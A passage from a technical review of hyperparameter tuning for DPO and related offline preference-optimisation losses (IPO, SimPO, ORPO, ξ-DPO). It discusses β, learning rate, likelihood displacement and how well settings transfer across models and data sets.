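| Margin | Factor σ(−m) | Log-ratio gap needed at β = 0.1 | Log-ratio gap needed at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 20 | 200 |
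| 4 | 0.02 | 40 | 400 |

Suppose the preferred and rejected replies each have 200 tokens, and the policy raises the log-probability of one as much as it lowers that of the other. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 requires each preferred token to become about 5% more likely on average and each rejected token about 5% less likely. At β = 0.01, the same margin requires each preferred token to become about 65% more likely on average, which is impossible if the reference model already gave those tokens an average probability of 0.7. Because a reply's log-probability can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit, much of the margin at small β has to come from making the rejected reply less likely.

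β also multiplies the whole gradient, so one might expect a small β to slow training down. With the usual optimiser, AdamW, it mostly doesn't. AdamW divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which cancels most of any constant factor. The learning rate then sets the size of each step, while β mainly decides when a pair stops contributing.

The learning rate and β therefore interact. In a short run with a low learning rate, the log-ratio gaps may stay far below 1/β, so every pair keeps a weight near one half and changing β has little effect. With a high learning rate, the policy soon moves far enough from the reference model that a moderate β would reduce the weights, but a very small β lets the policy keep moving away. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without the weighting factor could make the language model degenerate. A very small β nearly removes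 that factor by keeping it close to one half for every pair.

### The preferred reply can lose probability too

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two replies, so it can fall while both replies become less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred reply drops from −50 to −60 and that of the rejected reply drops from −52 to −90. The gap grows from 2 to 30, which lowers the loss, but the policy is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred reply.

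Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the data set's preferred replies even though training has reduced the loss. The lost probability must go to other text. They call the displacement benign if that text is about as good as the preferred reply, and catastrophic if it is much worse.

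Razin and colleagues showed that the problem can arise without the complications that earlier work had blamed: long replies, competing training examples, limited model capacity or the SFT stage. They trained three models with up to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96.

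Some of these drops in probability were harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that became more likely. IPO, a related loss function, produced similar results.

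This happens because of how a model computes logits. It summarises the text so far in a hidden vector, and each token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector, called its unembedding. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", a gradient step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". This also raises the logit of every other token whose unembedding points that way.

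Suppose unembeddings had only one dimension, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so the hidden vector moves in the positive direction. A move of 2 changes the logits by −4 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". If the three tokens start at 5%, 85% and 10%, they end at 0.1%, 13.5% and 86.4%. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", but the most likely answer is now "Yes".

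For longer replies, the similarity of the hidden vectors also matters. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the sums of the hidden vectors that the model produces along the preferred and the rejected reply. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\lVert s_w\rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score means that the replies in a pair are more similar and that the tendency towards displacement is stronger. Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

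The CHES score does not include β or the learning rate. The preference pairs and the model determine the direction in which probability tends to shift, and the hyperparameters affect how much of it shifts. Cautious settings can therefore limit the damage from bad pairs, but they also limit what the policy learns from good ones.

A related problem arises when the rejected reply is already unlikely. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 9%, and the rejected token D has 1%. A gradient step that lowers D's log-probability raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step size of 1, the four probabilities become 68.3%, 25.3%, 6.2% and 0.2%. B and C become less likely even though only D was penalised, so a preferred reply that contains B can become less likely too.

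*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which extends an analysis of single training updates to DPO, calls this concentration of probability the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, links the effect to "easy negatives", rejected replies on which the loss is already small. The weighting factor often doesn't reduce their gradient enough, so the rejected half of the update is too large and noisy. Lowering β makes this worse because the factor then takes longer to shrink.

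### Seventy configurations on five models

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much the learning rate and β matter in practice. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 258,622 pairs from the Dolci-Instruct-DPO data set. Each run went through the data once, in about 2,031 steps of 128 pairs.

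Mahadik and colleagues trained all five models with the same nine configurations, which combined learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then added configurations at each size where the results looked promising, for a total of 70 runs. The added learning rates ranged from 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the largest β was 0.08.

They scored the models on eleven benchmarks. Four were chat benchmarks in which a language model judged the replies, and they repeated these with two different judges. The other seven, which they call static, tested abilities such as mathematics, commonsense reasoning and following instructions.

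At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst configurations were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best model would be expected to beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. That gap is larger than DPO's gain over the SFT model, which was 176 points, or a win in 73.3% of comparisons. The worst configurations scored below the SFT model. The search covered eightfold ranges of both learning rate and β, which is not unusually wide.

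To compare choices across benchmarks with different scales, Mahadik and colleagues standardise each score by the mean and standard deviation of the tested configurations. They average these standardised scores into a total $Z$ and define the normalised regret of configuration $i$ as

$$\mathrm{Regret}_i=\frac{\max_j Z_j-Z_i}{\max_j Z_j-\min_j Z_j}$$

If the best configuration scores 1.2, the worst −0.8 and the chosen one 0.7, the regret is the chosen configuration's shortfall of 0.5 divided by the full range of 2, or 0.25. Regret therefore runs from 0 for the best configuration to 1 for the worst. It doesn't show how large the range is, so a regret of 1 is harmless if all the configurations score nearly the same.

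### Validation loss picks poor settings

Choosing DPO's hyperparameters by the loss on held-out data worked badly when Mahadik and colleagues tried it with 1,300 held-out pairs, although practitioners can use this method in most supervised training. The configuration with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones. For the smallest model, it was the worst configuration for chat.

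DPO's loss is an unreliable guide to benchmark scores, partly because β appears inside the loss. A policy with a log-ratio gap of 20 on some pair has a loss of 0.13 if β is 0.1 and 0.60 if β is 0.01, although its replies are the same in both cases. Even when learning rates were compared at a fixed β, the rank correlation between low loss and the average over all eleven benchmarks ranged from −0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest. Likelihood displacement suggests a deeper reason. The loss measures how the policy ranks two existing replies, and a policy can rank them well while giving most of its probability to other replies.

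In an earlier search, Mahadik and colleagues used an optimiser to minimise validation loss directly, with 20 runs at each model size. At 1.7 billion parameters, the lowest-loss run ranked 16th of 18 on chat. At 4 and 14 billion, however, the lowest-loss run did best on the static benchmarks. These runs started from differently trained SFT models, so their regrets are not comparable with those in the main results, but they show that validation loss can be a good guide to some outcomes but not others.

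The benchmarks disagreed among themselves as well. This table gives the best learning rate and β for each kind:

| Model size | Best for chat | Best for static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 |
| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.02 |

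For the three larger models, the best learning rates for the static benchmarks were five to ten times as high as the best rates for the chat benchmarks. A team that tuned DPO on mathematics and science questions could therefore end up with a poor chat model. The chat benchmarks ranked configurations fairly consistently, and the two judges' overall rankings had correlations of 0.90 or more for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. At 0.6 billion, the correlation was −0.27, possibly because the replies differed too little to judge.

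In seven of the ten cases, the best setting used a β of 0.01, the lowest value tested, so the best β may be lower still. The grid also omits 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, so the study doesn't show how that default would have performed.

### Good settings don't transfer reliably

Settings tuned on a small model may not work well on a large one. Mahadik and colleagues compared the chat rankings of the nine shared configurations across model sizes. The rankings for the two smallest models had a correlation of 0.70, and those for the three largest had correlations of 0.48 to 0.82 with each other. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, so the configurations that did better on the small models tended to do worse on the large ones.

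The best DPO configuration at one model size can be practically the worst at another. Across all eleven benchmarks together, the best shared configuration at 1.7 billion parameters had a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.01. At 4 billion parameters, the same configuration had a regret of 0.997, practically the worst of the nine, and the best configuration had the same β but half the learning rate. At 8 billion parameters, the configuration from the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a regret of only 0.287, so regret did not simply grow with the difference in model size.

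Mahadik and colleagues used one training seed per configuration, so their results can't distinguish an unlucky run from a bad setting. An unlucky run might explain the near-total regret at 4 billion parameters. Bad luck is less likely to explain the general pattern, because random failures would not produce consistent agreement within each group of models. However, that agreement is weaker on all eleven benchmarks together, where the correlation between the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models was −0.02.

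Changing the preference data also changed the best configuration. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the shared grid with UltraFeedback, another preference data set, starting from the same SFT models:

| Model size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci's best on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback's best on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
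| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best configuration on either data set was the worst of the nine on the other. Run length may be part of the reason, along with the content of the pairs. UltraFeedback has 60,000 training pairs, so one pass takes about 469 steps instead of 2,031. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best learning rate on UltraFeedback was four times as high and the run was about a quarter as long, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was nearly the same on both data sets. This would make sense if the total distance the weights move matters more than the learning rate itself. But it doesn't explain why the best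 β also rose fourfold, and the best learning rate on UltraFeedback was the highest one tested, so the match could be a coincidence.

Rankings of the same nine configurations were negatively correlated between model families, with a correlation of −0.67 between Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B and −0.40 between the two families' 8-billion-parameter models.

Short trial runs on the target model worked better than copying a configuration. After 600 steps, about 30% of a run, the ranking of configurations correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.63 for the 14-billion-parameter model. At 4 billion, the best configuration after 600 steps was also the best at the end. Training ten configurations for 30% of a run and finishing only the best one takes as much training as 3.7 full runs, instead of ten.

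Such a shortcut can still fail if the cut is made at the wrong step. In the UltraFeedback runs at 1.7 billion parameters, the correlation for chat was only 0.08 after 96 steps, about 20% of the run, but 0.72 after 144. Early scores are therefore safer for dropping the weakest candidates than for choosing the best one.

### What happens when β gets very small

The lowest β Mahadik and colleagues tested was 0.01. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) tested seven values from 0.2 down to 0.002. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs from the same Dolci data, at a fixed learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and averaged its scores on eleven benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering.

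Standard DPO performed best at a β of about 0.02, a fifth of the common default of 0.1. Performance improved as β fell to that value and dropped sharply below it. At 0.002, the model had lost almost all of its performance, and the decline affected all four groups of benchmarks.

Dutulescu and colleagues suspected that the rejected replies were responsible. A rejected solution to a mathematics problem may contain one wrong number and fifty tokens of correct working, and DPO penalises every token. Their method, GAW-PO, reduces the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients point in the same direction as those of preferred replies. With this change, performance kept improving as β fell, and the best average, 47.8%, came at β = 0.002.

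The control runs are more informative about DPO itself. One run at β = 0.002 gave every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, which roughly halves the penalty regardless of the token. This model averaged 45.7%, and one with random weights on the rejected tokens averaged 44.5%. Weakening the rejected half of the update was therefore enough to prevent most of the collapse. This supports the displacement and squeezing account, in which a small β does harm mainly by letting the policy push rejected replies down for too long.

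GAW-PO's reported lead of 0.97 points over standard DPO could come partly from its higher learning rate, which was 10⁻⁵ compared with 2 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. Both methods used β = 0.1 in this comparison. Lowering β to 0.002 raised GAW-PO's average by 5.8 points, six times its reported lead over DPO.

### A task where neither setting mattered much

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) found almost no sensitivity. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The correct label was the preferred reply and the incorrect label was the rejected one.

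Feng and Yang measured an accuracy of 89.72% at β = 0.1, 89.75% at 0.2 and 89.69% at 0.5. The best and worst differ by about 24 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set. They also tried learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the lowest was only slightly better. They ran each setting once, so differences this small may be noise. By comparison, replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered the best DPO accuracy from 90.05% to 88.48%.

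The task explains much of this. Feng and Yang wrote the DPO loss without a reference model, and the classifier chooses between only two labels. Let $z$ be the logit of the correct label minus that of the incorrect one. The supervised loss is then $-\log\sigma(z)$, and their DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$. β changes how large $z$ must become before the gradient fades, but accuracy depends only on whether $z$ is positive. Displacement can't occur either, because any probability the incorrect label loses must go to the correct one.

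The SFT model also had little left to learn, since its accuracy was already 89.87%, slightly above the reported results of the β sweep. The sweep covered only β values of 0.1 and higher, so it did not include the lower values at which Dutulescu and colleagues saw standard DPO collapse.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies on Dolci data seem to disagree about β = 0.01. Mahadik and colleagues found it was the best value at every model size when they averaged all eleven benchmarks, while Dutulescu and colleagues found it was already past the optimum. The learning rates probably explain much of this difference. At 8 billion parameters, the best run of Mahadik and colleagues combined β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate Dutulescu and colleagues used for their 7-billion-parameter model. Smaller steps keep the model closer to the reference model, which leaves less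 distance for β to control. The models and benchmarks also differed, and Dutulescu and colleagues did not repeat their sweep at a lower learning rate, which would have tested this explanation directly.

With a fairly high β and a low learning rate, the policy stays near the reference model, so moderate changes in either setting seem to do little harm. A lower β or a higher learning rate can produce a better model, but it also brings the policy closer to the point where training starts to destroy the SFT model's capabilities. That point varies with the model and the data.

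This helps explain why Rafailov and colleagues claim that DPO needs almost no tuning. Their default settings, a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, are fairly cautious, as is the β of 0.5 they used for summarisation. They acknowledge that they did not meaningfully tune β for summarisation and may have underestimated DPO as a result. Their success shows that one cautious configuration can produce a useful model, but not that other configurations would have done as well.

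## Do other offline losses need less tuning than DPO?

Many newer losses keep DPO's fixed preference pairs and change only the formula. Each is meant to remove one problem, such as margins that can grow without limit, a dependence on reply length, or the need for a reference model. Some also add a new hyperparameter.

### Four changes to the formula

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) deals with unbounded margins. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, so no gap is ever large enough. IPO gives the gap a target and penalises the squared distance from it:

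$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

IPO's target gap is 5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01, and the gradient pulls back any pair that overshoots it. IPO adds no hyperparameters. But if a run ends while most gaps are still well short of the target, the learning rate, rather than the target, determines how far the policy moves.

Length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) deals with reply length. A reply's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to be larger for long replies. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, a 50-token reply has a log-ratio of 2.5 and a 400-token reply has one of 20. At β = 0.1, the first adds 0.25 to the margin and the second adds 2, so one β can't suit both. LN-DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens, $|y|$:

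$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac{h_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{h_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\Big]\Big)$$

This also adds no setting, but β has to be much larger because it now multiplies an average per token.

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) normalises by length too, and drops the reference model. Let $a_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/|y|$ be the average log-probability of a reply's tokens. The loss is

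$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a_\theta(y_w)-a_\theta(y_l)]-\gamma\big)$$

The new setting is γ, the target margin. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* that LN-DPO has almost the same form as SimPO, except that its margin differs from pair to pair. Writing out the log-ratios shows that this margin is $\beta\,[a_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-a_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]$, where $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the same average under the reference model. SimPO therefore replaces a margin computed from the reference model for each pair with a single margin that the practitioner must choose. This saves memory, but nothing in the loss holds the policy near the SFT model.

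Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) removes both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. With $p(y)=\exp(a_\theta(y))$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised training loss on the preferred reply. The second compares the odds of the two replies and is weighted by a new setting, λ.

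### DPO's results spread out more

Ahrabian and colleagues wanted to know which loss would best suit someone who can't run a broad search. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on comparisons about safety and helpfulness from SafeRLHF, tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF, and scored its responses with a separate reward model. For DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO, they ran a grid over the learning rate, the number of epochs and the settings specific to each loss. They report using about 86,000 GPU hours but don't give the number of runs.

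The three losses had similar win rates at their best settings. DPO's best model beat the SFT model on 60.7% of prompts, and the win rates for LN-DPO and SimPO were 2.1% and 5.0% higher in relative terms. Reply length differed more, with LN-DPO's replies 16% shorter than DPO's and SimPO's 23% shorter.

DPO did worse against SimPO away from the best settings. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO won 47.5% of direct comparisons between the methods' best models, but only 44.3% between models at the 75th percentile of each method's runs. Lowering DPO's β improved its average results but widened the spread between runs, so they recommend 0.05 as a compromise. LN-DPO and SimPO varied less than DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest trying SimPO first, with β at 1 or 1.5 and γ at about 1.2.

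The choice of grids explains some of this. DPO's β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while LN-DPO's ranged from 1 to 3.5 and SimPO's from 1 to 2.5. These scales aren't directly comparable, but LN-DPO's can be converted. For replies of 120 tokens, about the average for the best DPO model, an LN-DPO β of 1 to 3.5 scales the log-ratios as much as a DPO β of 0.008 to 0.029. Only one of the five DPO values, 0.01, falls in that range. The other four are higher, which holds the model closer to the SFT model, and many DPO runs did fail to improve on the SFT model. LN-DPO might also have failed more often if its grid had included equivalently high values.

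Ahrabian and colleagues extended each range until results levelled off or became extremely variable, so the ranges are not arbitrary. The growing spread of results at low β is more reliable evidence than the overall distributions, because runs with the same β differ only in learning rate and number of epochs. This pattern also fits the interaction between β and the learning rate described in the previous section.

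### How much difference remains after tuning?

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses under nearly equal conditions. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on UltraFeedback for general chat, and also trained the smallest model on Reddit posts for summarisation. They tried at least six values of β for each loss, in most cases combined with three or four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.

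On summarisation, the losses were practically tied. GPT-4o preferred the tuned models' summaries to the comparison summaries 91.2% of the time for DPO, 91.4% for IPO, 91.6% for SimPO and 90.2% for ORPO, against 35.6% for the SFT model. The best and worst of the four losses differ by seven of the 500 test posts.

The 8-billion-parameter chat model gave similar results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. The SFT model won 2.6% of comparisons, DPO 19.0%, IPO 19.1%, ORPO 20.9% and SimPO 21.5%, with an uncertainty of about two points either way. The other four losses did worse, at 13.5% to 17.3%. These are pointwise, meaning they push each reply's score up or down separately, regardless of the gap between the two. Whether a loss compared the replies therefore mattered more than which formula it used to compare them.

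Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted win rate against KL divergence from the reference model, to see whether some losses improve quality more for the same divergence. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise losses reached higher win rates than the pointwise ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped. When tuning DPO, a high β keeps the policy near the reference model. ORPO has no reference model in its loss, so its KL divergence did not start near zero even at high β.

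The best settings show how well each loss's β carries over from one task or model to another:

| Loss | Llama 3B, summaries | Llama 3B, chat | Llama 8B, chat | Mistral 7B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.05 | 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | 10⁻⁶, β = 0.003 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.005 |
| IPO | 10⁻⁶, β = 0.005 | 7 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.001 | 10⁻⁶, β = 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.001 |
| SimPO | 3 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.5 | 7 × 10⁻⁷, β = 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁷, β = 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, β = 2 |
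| ORPO | 3 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.7 |

DPO's best β varied by a factor of 17, compared with 5 for IPO, 4 for SimPO and 3.5 for ORPO. Most of DPO's variation is between summaries and chat. DPO and IPO, which don't normalise by length, both needed a β at least five times as high for summaries, which are much shorter, as for chat with the same model. Neither SimPO nor ORPO, which do normalise, needed a large increase. This is what we would expect if the argument for length normalisation is correct, but four sets of best values from a coarse grid are weak evidence.

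IPO's bound probably had little effect on its results. At β = 0.001, the target gap is 500, and most pairs are unlikely to have reached it in one epoch at these learning rates.

None of the losses made the learning rate easier to choose. On Mistral, all four did best at 3 × 10⁻⁷, the lowest rate tested. On the larger Llama model, DPO and IPO did best at 10⁻⁶, the highest rate tested, and DPO might have improved further at a higher rate. SimPO did well on the Llama model with only one learning rate tried, but Gorbatovski and colleagues could choose that rate in advance because SimPO's developers had already worked with the same data and model size.

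Their work on ORPO also shows that a loss can be sensitive to a setting it leaves out. The original ORPO loss has no β, which is the same as fixing β at 1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues moved supervised training into a separate stage, added β to the preference term and tuned it, the win rate rose by 7.0 points on summarisation and, with the 8-billion-parameter model, by 3.5 points on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

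### Why SimPO's β and γ are hard to set

SimPO's two settings, β and γ, interact because the weight on a pair falls to one half when the gap in average log-probability reaches γ/β. With γ fixed, doubling β halves that gap. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ξ-DPO* that it also changes which pairs the policy learns from.

When γ = 0, raising β from 5 to 10 roughly doubles the size of the gradient with respect to the gap, from 4.6 to 9.9, for a pair that the policy ranks wrongly with a gap of −0.5. For a pair that it ranks correctly with a gap of +0.5, the gradient shrinks from 0.38 to 0.07, so the pair has almost no effect on training. The overall effect of a higher β therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind the data set contains, which practitioners rarely know.

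Fan and colleagues cite earlier DPO experiments in which increasing β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on data with small gaps between the replies, but raised it from 7% to 31% on data with large gaps.

They then tested γ themselves by training Pythia-2.8B with SimPO. On small-gap data, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On large-gap data, the same change lowered it only from 31.5% to 30.2%. They conclude that the right γ depends on the data. However, they used β = 2 for the small-gap data and β = 10 for the large-gap data, so the required gap γ/β fell from 3 to 0.5 on the small-gap data but only from 0.6 to 0.1 on the large-gap data. A required gap of 3 means that the preferred reply's tokens must be about 20 times as likely, on a geometric average, as the rejected reply's. That is extreme for any data set, so the 3.2% win rate at γ = 6 may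 have come from the low β rather than from the small gaps in the data.

Their replacement, ξ-DPO, divides the gap by the size of the two average log-probabilities together:

$$m=\frac{a_\theta(y_w)-a_\theta(y_l)}{|a_\theta(y_w)+a_\theta(y_l)|},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\xi\text{-DPO}}=\big(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi-m)\big)^2$$

Any β would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so it cancels. If the averages are −0.8 and −1.2, $m$ is 0.4/2, or 0.2. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so a pair has almost no influence once its ratio exceeds ξ. Without this step, the loss would pull well-separated pairs back together. When Fan and colleagues removed this step, one model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.

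To choose ξ, the practitioner computes $m$ for every pair with the untrained policy and takes a high percentile. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile for small-gap data and the 99.9th for large-gap data. On their four data sets, this rule gave ξ values from 0.28 to 0.9, so no single default would have matched it. ξ-DPO scored 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO on the length-adjusted measure.

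This replaces a two-dimensional search with a calculation, but the practitioner still has to choose the learning rate and decide whether their data set has small or large gaps. Fan and colleagues suggest looking at the reward model that ranked the replies, since a strong one can separate replies of similar quality and so produces small gaps. They tested percentiles from 90 to 95 on one small-gap data set and from 97 to 99.9 on one large-gap data set, and the length-adjusted win rate changed by 1.1 points or less. The highest percentile did best in both cases, so the optimum may lie above the range tested. They did not report the effect of applying the large-gap rule to small-gap data, which is the mistake a new user is most likely to make.

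### When ORPO's recommended learning rate failed

Recommended settings can fail badly in a new setting. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Their main sweep had 76 runs, covering supervised training, DPO, ORPO and SimPO on four sets of pairs. In a separate test, they tried the learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ that ORPO's developers recommend:

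| Model | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 76.1% | 48.2% |
| ORPO at 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 45.6% | 46.4% |
| ORPO at 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 68.4% | 48.2% |
| ORPO at 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 76.9% | 46.8% |

Dokmeci and colleagues attribute the failure to the mathematics task, where large updates may disrupt precise reasoning. The starting model could also explain it. ORPO was designed to train a base model directly, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been fine-tuned. In the chat experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO worked best at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ when it started from a base model, while its preference term alone worked best at 5 × 10⁻⁷ after SFT. This twentyfold difference appeared on general chat data rather than mathematics problems, though its size is approximate because the two searches covered separate ranges.

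The sweep gives mixed evidence on whether SimPO needs less tuning than DPO. On the best set of pairs, SimPO's six configurations all scored between 82.5% and 83.2% on GSM8K, while DPO's eight ranged from 77.3% to 81.2%. But SimPO's learning rates differed only by a factor of two, compared with a factor of seven for DPO, and each score comes from the best of five epochs in its run.

Accuracy can fall sharply in later epochs. On pairs from a tree search over solutions, SimPO's accuracy on MATH fell from 50.6% after one epoch to 9.8% after three. DPO fell from 49.2% to 37.8% by the fifth epoch, and ORPO finished at 50.8%. This order makes sense because ORPO has a supervised term and DPO has a reference model, while SimPO has neither. The runs used one seed and somewhat different learning rates, so they can't confirm the order. But they show that SimPO's stability across configurations in one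 experiment doesn't guarantee stability on other data sets or in longer runs.

### Authors search harder for their own method

Much of the evidence for new losses comes from the people who propose them. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear view of the problem because it lists the search ranges. AlphaDPO is a variant of SimPO that adjusts the margin for each pair according to how far the policy has moved from the reference model, with a new setting α for the strength of the adjustment. This table counts the combinations of loss-specific settings, leaving out the learning rate:

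| Study | DPO | IPO | ORPO | SimPO | New method | Lowest β for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 24 (AlphaDPO) | 0.01 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | 5 | not tested | not tested | 24 | 6 (LN-DPO) | 0.01 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | none | 0.001 |
| Dokmeci and colleagues | 3 | not tested | 1 | 3 | none | 0.01 |

Wu and colleagues searched four learning rates for every method, so the listed grids contain 12 configurations for DPO and 96 for AlphaDPO. Searching more configurations tends to raise the best score partly by chance. If every configuration were equally good and scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 96 would still average about 0.9 points higher than the best of 12.

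The position of the grid may matter more than its size. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best β was 0.003 for their 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.005 for Mistral, both below the lowest value that Wu and colleagues tried. The models and data were different, so this doesn't prove that Wu and colleagues tuned their DPO baseline poorly, but their search couldn't have found a best value that low. They say they took their search ranges from the papers that introduced each method, which can carry a narrow DPO grid from one comparison to the next.

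The listed grids for SimPO and AlphaDPO were equally large, which makes that comparison fairer. But the search for AlphaDPO went beyond its listed grid. The grid has γ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, while the final models used 0.15, 0.4 and 0.6. One of them also used an unlisted learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷. Wu and colleagues recommend defaults of β = 10 and α = 0.05, but three of their four final models changed at least one of them.

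## How does the sampling temperature used in training shape the model?

PPO's rollout temperature affects both which replies the policy learns from and which distribution PPO improves. For DPO, the temperature that matters is the one used to generate the replies in the preference pairs.

### PPO trains the distribution it samples from

If a PPO implementation samples replies at temperature τ and also divides the logits by τ when computing log-probabilities, the policy it optimises is the tempered distribution. The scored replies come from this distribution, the clipped ratio compares two versions of it, and the KL penalty measures its distance from the reference model at the same temperature. Sampling the same weights at another temperature later draws replies from a distribution that PPO never optimised.

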